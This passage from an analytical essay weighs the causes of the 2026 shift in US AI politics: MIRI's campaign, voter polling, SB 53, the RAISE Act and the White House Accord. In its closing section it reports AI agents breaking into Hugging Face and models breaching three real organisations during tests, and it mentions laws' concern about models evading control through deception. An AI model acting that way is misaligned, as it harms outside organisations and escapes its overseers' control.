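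Sanders is the politician with the clearest link to MIRI, since he met Yudkowsky and Soares at its Berkeley offices in February 2026. But he had called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025. MIRI may have given him extinction-related reasons for a policy he already wanted on other grounds.

On 12 September, a few days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI summarised its three steps as outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Coxon's post may have led Amodei to publish sooner, but he had already signed the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July. Mark Zuckerberg was unpersuaded, implying that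 the industry did not need to slow down together.

The federal response was much weaker than these declarations. According to Axios, Trump had said by 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as a promise by the companies to police themselves. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Moderates have asked for audits for years, but the accord has no legal force, so companies can abandon it. It also does nothing to stop anyone from building superintelligence, the technology MIRI warns about.

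### What voters want

The public supported AI regulation before Coxon posted. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the institute's poll of 10 and 11 June, in which 1,007 likely American voters chose between two policies at a time.

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% |
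| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

Voters prefer rules to a ban by three to one (middle row), which supports the moderates' case. But they would rather have a ban than nothing (last row), which supports MIRI's. So if Congress refuses to pass rules, the demand for a halt is less unpopular than its critics assume.

Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a February survey of 1,004 likely voters, seems to give MIRI far more support. Of those surveyed, 69 per cent agreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it, and 9 per cent disagreed. The June poll had a similar result. Its respondents rejected a ban by 66 to 21, but 82 per cent said that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. At least 48 per cent (66 + 82 −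 100) must therefore want companies to keep improving AI under rules and also want this condition on smarter-than-human AI.

MIRI wants to halt the development of more capable AI, which most voters rejected. But voters overwhelmingly accept MIRI's argument that we should wait because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Moderates could make knowing how to control one a condition of licensing, without asking for a halt today.

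The June poll also bears on the bargaining argument that a moderate law helps companies only if it makes a halt less likely. When asked about a local data centre built under no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent of voters would ban it. Support for a ban fell to 38 per cent when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. Rules therefore seem to reduce demand for prohibition somewhat, at least for data centres. That could give companies a reason to accept regulation, and MIRI a reason to worry that the September accord will weaken public demand for prohibition. But a voluntary promise may not have the same effect as a law, and voters in the poll preferred required reviews to voluntary ones by 65 to 22.

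Both sponsors want stricter rules for AI, and their questions reflect that. In the Future of Life Institute's overall choice, one side had humans in charge and children protected, while the other had AI moving fast and markets deciding what works. People also tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads to them, so the forced choices in the June poll are better evidence. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found support of between 59 and 78 per cent each time.

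Polling also leaves it unclear whether fear of losing control of AI has changed. In one account of the Seismic Foundation's findings, it fell from 67 to 36 per cent, while in the other it stayed at around 60. Seismic's large survey took place only once, in June 2025, so it can't show a trend by itself. The lower figure most likely comes from a different sort of question. For example, 60 per cent of people might say they worry about losing control when asked about that alone, but only 36 per cent might pick it from a list of worries.

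Repeated polling by the Pew Research Center supports the reading that concern held steady. The share of Americans who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, then stayed between 50 and 52 per cent until mid-2025. The question covers AI in general, so it can't confirm the figure of 60 per cent for loss of control, but a 31-point fall in one fear would be surprising while overall concern did not move. The fall to 36 per cent is too weak to cite as a trend unless the original questions behind it turn up.

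Pew's figures also cover most of the period of MIRI's public campaign before the book. Concern jumped in the year after ChatGPT appeared, then did not rise over the next two years, while people issued both hedged and unhedged warnings. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found that 56 per cent of likely voters were more concerned than excited and 18 per cent were more excited than concerned. Because Pew used different wording and did not limit its sample to likely voters, comparing the two polls does not show a rise.

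### The words in the rules

Some binding rules did pass, and none depends on the claim that AI will kill everyone. The main American texts describe the danger as follows.

| Text | Danger it describes | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (October 2023) | Serious risks to security and public health, including models that evade human control through deception | Binding until Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
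| California's SB 53 (signed September 2025) | "Catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act (final form in spring 2026) | Catastrophic harm, on a framework that builds on California's | Binding from January 2027 |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Superintelligence, in the title | Voluntary |

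SB 53, the successor to the vetoed SB 1047, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. MIRI also warns of this, but the law leaves out MIRI's further claim that such a model would kill everyone. A legislator could therefore vote for the bill out of fear of extinction or of a billion-dollar cyberattack.

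California's legislature passed SB 53 three days before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale, and New York's had passed the RAISE Act three months earlier. The governors signed both after publication, so the book could at most have affected the signatures and the final amendments. The TIME essay came early enough to influence both laws, but any effect it had is hard to separate from that of other events in 2023.

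This record supports the view of the friend of Soares who helped draft SB 1047 and wished it had been milder. After the veto, California passed SB 53, a weaker law written in the cautious vocabulary of catastrophic risk. Soares could answer that he predicted this. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Both sides can cite these laws as evidence for their view because they disagree about whether such laws are worth having.

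### Sharing out the credit

The politics of AI changed more between February and September 2026 than in the previous three years, and at least four developments could explain why. Campaigners had become louder, AI systems had become more capable, and Americans had turned against data centres. The fourth development was security breaches by AI systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and at the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

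Lichtenberg gives the last of these the most weight. Three trackers found that opinion on data centres moved in February and March from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 77 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict building. This opposition was probably the largest real constraint the public put on AI companies all year. It formed before the July break-ins and Coxon's post, and the evidence suggests it was mainly about power bills and neighbourhoods.

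The break-ins fit the timing of the politicians' reactions better. They also fit the change Engagious saw in its groups after describing the Hugging Face breach to them. But most participants had not known about the breach, so it can hardly have changed general opinion, though it could have influenced senators, journalists and AI company staff, who follow such news.

Part of the reaction may have come from people repeating one another. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep repeating it. In a related process, the information cascade, a long list of endorsements can add very little evidence. Suppose that each politician privately judges a danger correctly two times in three, and that they speak one after another. If the first two both call it real, the third should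 agree even if she privately judged otherwise, because two opinions outweigh one, and so should everyone after her. When the first two agree, they are both wrong one time in five, and a hundred further endorsements do not reduce that chance. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right or that he was wrong.

Even with perfect records, it would be hard to divide the credit among the causes, because they may have worked only in combination. The table gives invented numbers of senators who speak publicly about extinction.

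| | No break-ins | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 2 | 12 |
| Campaign | 5 | 30 |

On these numbers, the campaign adds 3 senators without the break-ins and 18 with them. A sceptic can truthfully say that campaigning achieved almost nothing until the break-ins happened, and a campaigner can truthfully say that without her work most of the 30 senators would have stayed silent, because nobody would have told them what the break-ins meant. One way to divide the credit is to average each cause's effect over the two orders in which the causes could arrive. This gives the campaign 10.5 of the 28 extra senators ((3 + 18) / 2) and the break-ins 17.5 ((10 + 25) / 2).

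Nobody can fill in the real table, because 2026 happened only once. Researchers could get closer by comparing legislators campaigners had briefed before July with similar ones they had not, and counting how many in each group spoke up after the break-ins. ControlAI has dated lists of the British and Canadian lawmakers it briefed. It did not choose them at random, so the comparison would need to account for what each lawmaker had said about AI before the briefing.

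That design would measure the effect of campaigning about extinction as a risk, because ControlAI describes it that way. To learn what MIRI's certainty adds, researchers would also need legislators who had heard only the unhedged version, and there were probably few of those by September 2026. A senator who had met Soares had probably also heard from Hinton, read about the break-ins and received angry letters about a data centre.
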